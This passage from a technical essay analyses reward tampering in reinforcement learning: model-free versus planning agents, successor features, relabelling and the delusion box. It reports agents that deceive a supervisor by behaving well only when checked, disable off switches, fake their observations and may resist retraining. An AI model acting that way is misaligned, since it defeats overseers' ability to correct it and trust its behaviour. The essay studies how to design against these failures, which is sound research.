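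All of this assumes that the learner can tell a tampered situation from an untampered one. If it could see only the current step number, both choices would lead to the same stored estimate $V$ for step two. One-step Q-learning would then compare $0 + V$ for tampering with $1 + V$ for work, and choose work. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter include a similar condition, that an agent can learn to tamper if its trained model can predict the effect. But it would be unwise to rely on the agent's ignorance, because many model-free agents, including MR.Q, add up several received rewards before using a stored estimate. With two rewards in the sum, tampering gets $0 + 10$ and work gets $1 + 1$, so the learner would prefer tampering even if it couldn't see that anything had changed.

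### Q-learning ignores interruptions, but not tampering

Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, as has been suggested, and this might seem to offer a way out, since TI-ignoring planners have no instrumental goal to influence their reward function. Part of the evidence comes from *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), which studies an agent whose chosen action does not always occur, for example because a supervisor overrides it or a damaged motor does something else. In the paper's model, $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is the probability that action $a$ occurs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$.

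Q-learning updates its estimate for the action that occurred, and it computes its target as if the agent will take the best available action next, whether or not a supervisor would allow it. The target therefore does not depend on the rule $\mathcal{P}_A$. Langlois and Everitt prove that the estimates converge to the values that would be optimal if nobody ever modified an action, as long as every action keeps occurring in every state.

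SARSA's target uses the value of the next action, where Q-learning uses the maximum value over all actions. If the next action is the one that actually occurred, an interruption lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to it, and the agent learns to avoid situations where it gets interrupted. Langlois and Everitt call this version empirical SARSA. Their alternative, virtual SARSA, draws the next action from the agent's own policy and ends up ignoring modifications, as Q-learning does.

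Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms in a small environment with a flawed reward function. The agent can do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a reward of $-3$. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept catching it. Empirical SARSA learned to stay in simulation and exploit the flaw there for 1. An evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that earn the most, earned the most reward. It learned to deceive the supervisor by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality.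 Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's poor result arguably preferable because it makes the flaw easy to see.

The same blindness can hurt the agent. In two gridworlds, Q-learning left its off switch alone, which is desirable, but drank whisky that made its later actions erratic. Empirical SARSA avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

None of this protects ordinary Q-learning from tampered rewards. In Langlois and Everitt's model, the reward function never changes. Q-learning ignores anything that comes between the agent's choice and the action that occurs, but it learns from everything the action then causes. They point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the designers treated drunkenness as part of the world's response to the agent's choices. A flipped parameter tile is part of the world's response because it changes the next state and then the reward, so Q-learning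 learns the value of flipping it.

"TI-ignoring" describes what an agent assumes about its own later actions. Protection against tampering also depends on scoring every future state with the present reward function, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't do. An agent that ignores interruptions and learns from the reward signal would still value tampering at 90.

### What it costs to refuse the signal

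The direct alternative is a planner that scores its predicted futures with a trusted reward function. Such a planner needs query access, and it must predict states in a form that the reward function can read. That is easy in a gridworld. But TD-MPC2, the planning agent that MR.Q outperformed on several benchmarks, predicts compressed codes instead of future camera images, and a reward program written for images can't read those codes. TD-MPC2 instead learns to predict reward from the codes, using the rewards it has received. A designer who distrusted those rewards would have to train the predictor on trusted rewards or build a world model that predicts the inputs that the reward program normally reads.

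The planner also needs its world model to be accurate, and small errors accumulate over a long simulation. Better models don't remove every difficulty, however, as Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show with a simple chain of states. Only one of $A$ actions moves the agent along the chain, and any other action ends its chances of reward. If a planner samples $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions, the probability that at least one of them stays on the chain is

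$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With ten actions and 1,000 samples, this probability is about 0.63 for sequences of three actions and about one in ten million for sequences of ten, even with a perfect model. Better planners use a learned policy to suggest promising sequences, but the number of possibilities still grows quickly, which is one reason they commonly look only three steps ahead. They therefore rely on a learned value for everything after that, and the ten-step example shows how that value can reintroduce tampering.

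Adding a planner to a working model-free agent can also make the agent worse. When Chang and colleagues gave MR.Q the same search procedure that TD-MPC2 uses, its average score on the Gym benchmark of simulated robots fell from 1.46 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is the score of TD3, an older model-free method. The search picked actions that the learned policy would not have picked, and the value function overestimated their returns. Chang and colleagues largely fixed this by training ten value functions and always using the lowest estimate. The resulting agent, MRS.Q, scored 1.54 on Gym and was the best overall on three of four benchmarks.

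To achieve this improvement, MRS.Q keeps ten value functions and searches at every step. Chang and colleagues call the computation this requires substantial, comparable to that of TD-MPC2 and significantly higher than that of MR.Q. The extra computation was worthwhile on some tasks. On simulated humanoids with hands, MRS.Q scored 0.58 and MR.Q scored 0.31. On the DeepMind Control Suite, MRS.Q did slightly worse than MR.Q, at 0.81 against 0.84.

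Planning still requires computation after training. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this computation was unnecessary for planners that control simulated robots and other objects from images. A typical planner considers 300 sequences of actions and refines them 30 times, so it scores 9,000 sequences each time it plans. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, one planner succeeded 96 percent of the time with either 9,000 sequences or 2,400. Across 16 combinations of planner and task, the reduced number of sequences averaged 30 percent of the original, and in 14 of them the success rate fell by no more than two percentage points. In one case, planning time dropped from 34.28 seconds per episode to 10.93. Some combinations needed only 3.3 percent of the original number of sequences and others needed 80 percent, so designers can't count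 on a large saving without testing for it.

Those planners score a sequence inside the world model by comparing the predicted result with a goal. If a person scored the sequences instead, at one second each, a single round of planning would take 40 minutes for 2,400 sequences and two and a half hours for 9,000. A program that took a hundredth of a second per sequence would still need 24 seconds for 2,400. A model-free learner needs one reward per real step, so the same person could keep up with an agent that acts once a second.

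World models can also save something, namely experience. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard theoretical comparison. Take an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in which the learner can sample the result of any action in any state. To learn to within an error of $\varepsilon$, every method needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

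samples in the worst case. Plain Q-learning can need $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many, which is a factor of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, although a refinement called variance reduction can close the gap. Model-based methods often reach the lower limit, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but they use more memory and computation. With 1,000 states and four actions, for example, Q-learning stores 4,000 numbers, while a full table of transition probabilities has four million entries.

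Recent experiments give mixed evidence on how much this matters in practice. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports results for language agents trained in two text-based environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Ordinary PPO used 150,000 real steps on ALFWorld and 156,000 on ScienceWorld. A version with a world model used 102,000 and 128,000, respectively, and ended with a higher success rate on both. The world model required additional GPUs during training, but the finished policy acts without it, so a designer can train with a world model without making the agent plan at every decision.

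Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found no such advantage when they trained single agents on many control tasks at once. After 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt, a large agent built around a world model, in all ten groups of tasks, and took less computing time. Even TD3, which lacks MR.Q's predictive features, matched or beat Newt in the four groups where they compared the two. Planning therefore doesn't reliably reduce the amount of experience an agent needs, but it takes more computation in nearly every comparison.

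### Stored values adjust slowly when the goal changes

A model-free agent can act quickly and with little computation because it has already stored an estimate of the total future reward from each action. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) call this estimate a cached value in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. A cached value does not record which outcome made the action worthwhile. If that outcome loses its value, the cached value stays the same until the agent has new experience.

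Psychologists have tested for this in rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so that it can't learn anything new about the result of pressing. Rats that had moderate training press much less than before, but rats trained extensively on a single lever keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

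Daw and colleagues explain this by supposing that the brain has both a planner and a cache, and relies on whichever has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. The planner makes better use of limited experience, but each additional step of search adds error. The cache learns slowly but doesn't need to search. In their simulations, the planner controlled behaviour early in training, and the cache took over the lever press later. When two actions led to two different foods, the planner stayed in control, as it seems to in rats. They aimed to reproduce the general pattern of the experiments rather than fit the exact numbers, so the simulations support the explanation but don't rule out others.

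The same thing happens in the five-cell corridor. After training, the estimates for moving towards the goal were 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the designers now decide that reaching the goal is worth nothing. A planner that reads the new reward function immediately values all three moves at 0. The Q-learner has to reach the goal again before its last estimate falls to 0, and it needs at least two more episodes before its estimate for the first cell changes.

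This is a drawback even when nobody tampers. The main attraction of a TI-ignoring planner is that it accepts a correction and acts on it at the next step. A Q-learner might not resist the correction either, but it would keep gathering rocks until it updated the values it learned before the correction, which could take a long time in a large environment.

### Hard, but not impossible

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter remarked in 2019, in a parenthesis and without an argument, that model-free algorithms may be harder to convert to current-RF optimisation. Current-RF optimisation doesn't require a planner, though the remark is easy to read as saying that it does.

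A model-free learner can still use a reward function to evaluate states it has visited. A designer could keep a copy of the original function out of the agent's reach and replace $r$ with that copy's output in every update, which is a form of relabelling. In the ten-step example, Q-learning would then converge to values of 10 for work and 0 for tampering. It would need no world model or planning, only one call to the reward function per real step. Most of the drawbacks of refusing the signal come from planning, so this learner avoids them. It still needs a reward function that the designer can run on demand, and it still adjusts slowly if the designer later changes that function.

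A learner that receives only states, actions and rewards cannot always tell tampering from good work. Two environments can show the agent exactly the same states and rewards, even though the choice that yields 90 is tampering in one and, in the other, a better way of doing the task that the designers would welcome. The learner will behave identically in both, so it must get one of them wrong. Adding a world model doesn't help, because a planner that learned its reward predictor from the same data would have the same problem. Telling the two cases apart requires something beyond that data, such as a trusted copy of the reward function or a check on each experience before the learner uses it.

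Everitt, Kumar and Hutter built a model-free current-RF agent that did not tamper with its reward in their gridworld experiments. It learned one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and the current reward parameters determined which one it maximised. When the parameters changed, it could switch without relearning anything. However, the designers had to know in advance that rocks and diamonds were the only things a reward function might ever reward, which is easy to arrange in a gridworld but much harder for a kitchen robot.

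## Learning what happens separately from how it is valued

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues built a model-free agent for a grid world with a mechanic from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which words on the board set the rules and the player can push them around. The reward word named diamonds, but the grid held more rocks than diamonds, so an agent could earn the most by pushing the word and then collecting rocks. The model-free agent used two value functions, $V_{\text{diamond}}$ and $V_{\text{rock}}$, instead of learning to predict reward, and maximised whichever one the word currently named.

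Pushing the word brings no diamond closer to the goal area, so it does not increase $V_{\text{diamond}}$, and the agent left the word alone without having to simulate any plans.

However, nothing stops the agent from bumping the word by accident on its way somewhere else. If it does, it starts maximising $V_{\text{rock}}$ and collects rocks from then on.

### Predicting features instead of reward

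Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version of the same trick. A designer describes each step with a short list of numbers $\phi$, called features, and writes the reward as a weighted sum of them:

$$r = \phi \cdot w = \phi_1 w_1 + \dots + \phi_d w_d$$

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the features are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area, and the weights $w$ are the two reward parameters. For a policy $\pi$, the successor features are the discounted totals of the features that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

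$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_{(0)} + \gamma \phi_{(1)} + \gamma^2 \phi_{(2)} + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Here $\phi_{(j)}$ is the whole list of features at step $j$. Since every step's reward uses the same weights, the value of an action is just

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The agent can learn $\psi$ with almost the same update as Q-learning:

$$\psi_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,\psi_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\left[\phi + \gamma\, \psi_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

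where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in the new state. The features have taken the place of the reward, and the reward that arrived doesn't appear anywhere in the update.

Each entry of $\psi$ is a general value function, Richard Sutton and colleagues' term for a value function that can add up any signal in place of reward. Barreto and colleagues connect their method to Sutton's hypothesis that an agent could store its relevant knowledge of the world as many such predictions.

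In the five-cell corridor, suppose the agent uses a single feature that equals 1 when it enters the goal. The learned numbers 0.81, 0.9 and 1 are then successor features, and with $w = 1$ they are also the values. If the designers decide that the goal is worth nothing, they set $w = 0$ and all three values immediately drop to 0. The Q-learner had to walk back to the goal and then unlearn its estimates one cell at a time.

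Whether this prevents tampering depends on where $w$ comes from. In Barreto and colleagues' algorithm, the agent fits $w$ to the rewards it receives. If one of the features reveals whether someone has flipped a reward parameter, the fit can give that feature a positive weight, and the agent again has a reason to tamper. For current-RF optimisation, the designer has to read $w$ from the current reward function, as the 2019 agent read it from the word on the board.

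### Three diamonds or five rocks

Suppose an agent has learned two policies for an episode without discounting. One gathers three diamonds. The other steps on the rock tile, which flips the rock parameter from $-1$ to $+1$, and then gathers five rocks. For simplicity, each object counts once, when it enters the goal area.

| Policy | $\psi$ (diamonds, rocks) | Reward that arrives | Value with $w = (1,-1)$ | Value with $w = (-1,1)$ |
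|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather diamonds | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Tamper, then gather rocks | (0, 5) | 5 | −5 | 5 |

The column of arriving rewards assumes that the parameters start at $(1,-1)$. A learner that relies on this column prefers tampering, which it values at 5, to the diamonds, which it values at 3. An agent that multiplies $\psi$ by its current weights prefers the diamonds, because it values them at 3 and tampering at $-5$. If the user later changes the weights to $(-1,1)$, the same stored predictions give $-3$ for the diamonds and 5 for the other option, and the agent switches at its next step without relearning anything.

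However, the rock-gathering policy still begins by stepping on the rock tile. The user has just set the rock parameter to $+1$, so this step flips it back to $-1$ and leaves the agent with weights of $(-1,-1)$, which nobody wanted. To avoid this, the agent would need another stored policy that gathers rocks without stepping on the tile.

With several stored policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, the agent doesn't have to commit to one for the whole episode. At every step it can choose

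$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

so it takes the action that looks best according to any of its policies, and then it looks again. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state, if the predictions are exact. It can be better than all of them, for example when one policy is good in the first room and another in the second. If the estimated values are off by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an error of 0.1 could therefore cost as much as 4.

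Barreto and colleagues tested this in a four-room environment with three kinds of object to pick up. The agent faced 250 tasks in a row, each lasting 20,000 steps, and the reward for each kind of object changed with each task. Its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing old policies, whose return was about twice that of Q-learning. A version that had to learn its own features did at least as well. However, it learned them from rewards received in the first 20 tasks, which is a bad idea if some of those rewards might have been tampered with.

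### What the agent assumes it will do next

The next action $a'$ in the update looks like a detail, but it settles how the agent treats changes to its own goal.

In Barreto and colleagues' algorithm, $a'$ is the action the stored policy would choose. The algorithm therefore predicts what would happen if the agent kept following that policy, even if its weights change on the way. It still predicts three diamonds from a shortcut across a parameter tile, although the agent would actually start gathering rocks as soon as it had crossed. This makes the agent TI-ignoring, meaning that it neither seeks out the tile nor avoids it.

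A designer could instead let $a'$ be the action the agent actually takes, given the weights it holds by then, and include those weights in the state. After a few crossings, $\psi$ for the shortcut would predict rocks, and an agent that currently wants diamonds would avoid the tile. It would avoid a user who wanted to correct it for the same reason. So the choice between protecting a reward function and accepting corrections, which planners also face, depends here on a single term in the model-free update, $a'$.

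One can also keep the TI-ignoring version and make accidents less likely. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving a negative reward for walking over the parameter tiles. With successor features, this requires a third feature, with a weight of $-1$, that counts steps onto those tiles. A route that gathers three diamonds and crosses one tile scores $3 - 1 = 2$, so the agent prefers a route that gathers three diamonds without crossing any. The penalty depends on the agent's position and not on the parameters' values, so the reward function remains state-based. But whoever specifies the penalty has to know where the tiles are, and Everitt and colleagues leave open whether such a penalty could be specified robustly in a more complex environment.

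Switching goals quickly also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can start a diamond-making process that is hard to stop. The user wants at most a million diamonds, and the agent may be able to predict this, but its current reward function values diamonds, so it starts the process anyway. When the user changes the reward function after the millionth diamond, the agent adopts the new goal immediately, but the process keeps making diamonds.

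### Rescoring old experience

Unlike successor features, relabelling works even for goals that a designer can't write as a weighted sum. Many model-free agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they learn from repeatedly. A designer can recompute every stored reward with the current reward function and train an ordinary Q-function on the result, which gives $Q_\theta$ for the current parameters $\theta$. The agent keeps only this one set of estimates and rebuilds it whenever $\theta$ changes.

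*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses this method for an agent that learns from human preferences. A person compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict the person's choices, and the agent learns from the model's scores. Every time the model changes, the algorithm relabels the entire buffer. It does this because the agent reuses old experience and would otherwise learn from the scores of several outdated reward models, not because relabelling might prevent tampering. Earlier work had avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need much more of it. *PRIMT* (2025), a later method for learning from preferences, builds on PEBBLE and relabels in the same way.

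Relabelling and replaying stored experience can greatly reduce how much new experience an agent needs. In the corridor, when the goal has lost its value, the agent can relabel the reward for the stored step into the goal as 0, then replay its three stored moves, starting with the one nearest the goal. This lowers all three estimates to 0 without the agent taking another step.

Each change to the reward function requires a pass through the buffer to relabel it, then a period of retraining. For a buffer of a million steps, a program that took a hundredth of a second per step would need almost three hours for the pass alone, and a person who took one second per step would need more than eleven days. A learned reward model is useful here because a neural network can score many steps at once. Until the retraining finishes, the agent's estimates mix the old goal with the new one, and it is hard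 to predict what an agent acting on them would do. Relabelling also can't supply experience that the agent never had. If the buffer contains no rocks, the agent can learn little from relabelling it with a reward function that favours rocks.

### Training before anyone has chosen a goal

A designer who expects the goal to change often might want an agent that is ready for any goal, which is what zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to produce. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which the agent trains without knowing which reward functions it will later serve. When it gets one, it must act well without further training or planning. Such an agent has no task reward to tamper with during training.

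The simplest design would be a large library of policies with successor features, but searching the library takes longer as it grows. Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, avoid the search. They start from the successor measure, which is the discounted time the agent will spend in each state after taking an action. One network, $B$, turns each state into a short vector. Another, $F$, turns a state, an action and a policy's code $z$ into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until $F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')$ matches the discounted time that policy will spend in $s'$, relative to how common $s'$ is in the data.

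When a reward function $r$ arrives, the designer runs it on $n$ recorded states and computes

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i), \qquad Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

The vector $z$ summarises the goal and also selects the policy for it, so the agent doesn't need to search for one. The agent needs query access to the reward function only for states that have already been recorded, and it can use that access once per goal instead of thousands of times per decision.

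Probably the most ambitious test so far used Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained it using about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings, then gave it 45 reward functions for behaviours such as jumping and moving forward. On average it reached 61 percent of the score of the model-free method TD3, which they trained from scratch for each reward function. A larger version reached 72 percent.

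The models compare more favourably with planning. An idealised planner scored 178.5 on average, against 151.7 for the smaller model and 179.9 for the larger one. The planner took at least 30 minutes for an episode of 300 steps, which is ten seconds of movement. The smaller model took about 12 seconds: seven to run the reward function over stored states, three to compute $z$ and two to act. Tirinzoni and colleagues warn that such timings depend on the implementation, but with a 150-fold difference, the smaller model would probably still be much faster under another implementation.

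This is close to ideal for an agent that has to follow its current reward function, because it combines the speed of a model-free policy with the ability to change goals in ten seconds. However, Meta Motivo perceives only its own body and can't navigate or handle objects, so it couldn't have pushed a reward word even if there had been one. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at this scale in a world where the agent could reach its own reward function.

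Learning an accurate successor measure for all policies also requires a significant amount of observed experience, according to *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025). *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind performed worse when trained on small datasets with little variety, a problem that a more conservative variant addresses. Tirinzoni and colleagues observed that with poor data these models tend to collapse to a few policies, which defeats their purpose. They therefore added the motion-capture recordings, but their model still struggles with movements far from the recorded ones, such as movements on the ground.

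### Goals that don't fit the features

Suppose the user wants exactly one diamond in the goal area, so the reward is 1 for one diamond and 0 for none or two. The only feature is the number of diamonds. A common way to find the weight, given for example in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is least squares, which for a single feature comes to

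$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi r]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi^2]} = \frac{(0 + 1 + 0)/3}{(0 + 1 + 4)/3} = 0.2$$

if all three counts are equally common in the data. The agent then values one diamond at 0.2 and two at 0.4, so it goes and fetches the second diamond. Nobody has tampered with anything, and the reward function was correct. The mistake came from squeezing it into a feature that couldn't express it. A feature for "exactly one diamond" would solve the problem, if the designer had thought of it in advance.

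A designer could use one feature for every state, so that the features can express any reward that depends on the state. This is Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993, the ancestor of all these methods. In an environment with 1,000 states and four actions, it takes $1{,}000 \times 4 \times 1{,}000$ numbers, or four million, for a single policy, compared with 8,000 if there were only two features. A full table of transition probabilities also has four million entries, so the agent still avoids planning but no longer needs less memory than an agent with a world model.

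In practice, designers let a network find a moderate number of features. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as training a network to compress states and reconstruct them. Features learned this way don't depend on received reward, but they aren't guaranteed to include what the user will turn out to care about. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves that some performance guarantee still holds for rewards that the features can't express exactly.

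### Predictions for the wrong policy

Even with perfect features, $\psi$ describes only the policies that the agent has learned. If the user now wants the goal area kept empty, so that $w = (-1,-1)$, the diamond and rock policies from the table score $-3$ and $-5$. Doing nothing would score 0, but the agent has no stored prediction for that policy, and generalised policy improvement guarantees only that the agent will score at least $-3$.

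Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss compared with the best possible policy. If the agent has learned optimal policies for the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, its loss under new weights $w$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and the predictions are exact, and the user reverses the weights from $(1,-1)$ to $(-1,1)$. The distance between them is about 2.83, so the bound is about 57. But no reward in this setting can exceed about 1.41 per step in either direction, so no policy could lose more than about 28 anyway. The bound is useless for a complete reversal unless the agent has already trained on something close to the new goal. Corrections to a badly wrong reward function may well be of this kind.

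Prediction errors make this worse, because the agent takes the highest of many estimates, which tends to be too high. Barreto and colleagues address this by continuing to train whichever prediction determined the action.

The environment may also change. A planner with an up-to-date map can plan around a new wall, but $\psi$ still encodes the old routes. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of weights that describes how the environment responds to actions. On a grid with unfamiliar combinations of rewards and dynamics, the agent reached 93.6 percent policy accuracy, compared with 86.7 percent for a method that adapts only to new rewards. The added weights have to describe the change, so this works for conditions that vary in known ways, such as friction or wind.

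Successor features also depend on whatever measures the features. A program that counts diamonds from a camera image may count a photograph of a diamond, and an agent that learns this can raise its predicted diamond count without moving a diamond. Reading $w$ from the right reward function doesn't fix this, because the error is in the count.

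## Computing reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its sensors

Current-RF optimisation protects the program that counts the diamonds, but not the camera image that the program reads. To stop an agent from faking the image, designers have to change what the reward function reads.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave this problem its best-known form in 2011. They put a device called a delusion box between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$ for the box to run. If the world sends out the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

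$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first, the box runs a program that changes nothing. Ring and Orseau then ask which kinds of agent would reprogram it. They answer with informal arguments rather than full proofs.

A reinforcement learner would. Its reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of its observation, so it can have the box replace that number with 1. Suppose it assigns probability $p$ to the box existing, and would expect an average reward of $\bar r$ without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

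$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For $\bar r = 0.5$ the threshold is about 0.67, and for $\bar r = 0.9$ it is about 0.91.

This agent overwrites the reward itself. A second agent is more troubling because it has no reward signal to overwrite, yet it still uses the box. It judges every plan with a fixed function that checks whether its observations so far show that it has reached its goal, so it uses the box to feed itself the shortest series of observations that passes the check. A third agent, which scores points for predicting its next observation, uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only a fourth agent, which seeks knowledge of its environment, leaves the box alone most of the time, because it learns nothing about the world from a program it wrote itself.

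### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues built a delusion box into the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. In this version, the agent sees only four tiles, above it and to its right, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Whenever the agent visits a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view. Another tile adds fake rocks. The fakes work like pictures taped to a camera lens, so they move with the agent. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all fall off.

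The agent gets the most observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area, without needing to move the real diamond.

The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the agent has changed how the image relates to the diamonds. That relation also changes when a robot turns its head, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended.

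An agent that steers by the same camera its reward function uses blocks its own view when it covers that camera to tamper with its reward. The incentive to tamper is stronger if the reward function has a separate camera, because the agent can cover it and still see.

### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to give the reward function the agent's entire record of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is enough in principle, because if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a designer can reward the agent only as long as its record matches that policy. In the gridworld, the reward function would reward an agent that moves one step up, then one step right, and then stops. An agent that collected fake diamonds instead would get no reward.

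But a designer who can write down those steps could program the agent to take them. A useful reward function has to recognise a finished task however the agent completed it. The designer could make the function ignore any diamond that appears just after a visit to the tape tile, but would need to know about the tile and every other way of faking a diamond.

A history-based reward requires only a log, not a world model, so a model-free learner could use it. The learner's value estimates would have to depend on the history too, because whether an image earns a reward may now depend on what came before it. No table could hold an estimate for every possible history, so the learner would need a compact summary of the history.

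### Scoring the model's version of events

The agent's beliefs about the world are one such summary. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains the idea using his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. Watching a film fills his view with invented events but doesn't change what he believes about the dogs.

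Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It first learns a model $q_0$, the program that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, with a preference for short programs. It then computes utility from the model's internal states:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible history of those internal states, and $P(z \mid h, q_0)$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. Observations matter only as evidence about $z$, so the agent gets no reward just for making them look good.

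In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent can watch a switch that takes a random value every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the switch's actual new position. It can also overwrite its own view of the switch. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of $0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875$. If it overwrites its view, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it keeps watching. An agent scored on what it sees would instead overwrite its view to match its last action every time, and average 1.

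Hibbard explains in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that this only seems to contradict Ring and Orseau. Their deluded agents compute utility from observations alone, while his utility calculation also takes the agent's actions into account. In the gridworld, the agent's model can attribute the new diamonds to tape because it has a record that the agent just visited the tape tile.

Hibbard argues from examples and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents. He also notes an exception in deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model can work out the state of the world without observing it, so it loses nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard (2013), *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, illustrates the need for an accurate model with a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

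*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* adds that computing reward from beliefs helps only if the utility function depends on the right beliefs. It splits the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and whatever the agent has done to its own sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent has no reason to delude itself. But an accurate model of the world also includes the sensors, so a utility function computed from that model can still give a high score when the reward sensor shows 1. An agent with that utility function will use the delusion box.

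### When the model changes, so does the goal

Suppose the model stores its belief about the diamond as two numbers, the probability that the diamond is in the goal area and the probability that it isn't. If the model is 90 percent confident that the diamond is there, it stores $(0.9, 0.1)$, and the reward function returns the first number. After further training, the model might store the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. Everitt and colleagues use these two encodings to show how the meaning of a belief-based reward can reverse. The reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1, although the diamond hasn't moved and the agent is as confident as before. The agent then gets more reward by keeping the diamond out of the goal area.

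Better predictions don't ensure that a world model measures distances to goals correctly. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) study planners that use latent states, the compressed codes in which a world model stores what it has seen. They prove that two equally accurate models can disagree about which of two goals is closer. For example, if the agent is at the origin, a goal at $(1,0)$ is closer than one at $(0,2)$. Multiplying the first coordinate by 4 throughout the model leaves its predictions exactly as good, but the first goal is then at distance 4 and the second, still at distance 2, is closer.

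An agent can respond to such changes in the same two ways as to changes in the reward function. A TI-considering agent expects its later selves to act on beliefs from the new model, so it may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model. It could also accept a new model if the reward function changed to match. This is awkward for designers who want the agent to keep learning about the world, since the agent may resist training that would improve its predictions.

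A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will always use its present model. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. It therefore won't resist retraining. But if the designers retrain the model and forget to update the reward function to match, the agent will pursue the scrambled reward that results.

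### What the beliefs have to contain

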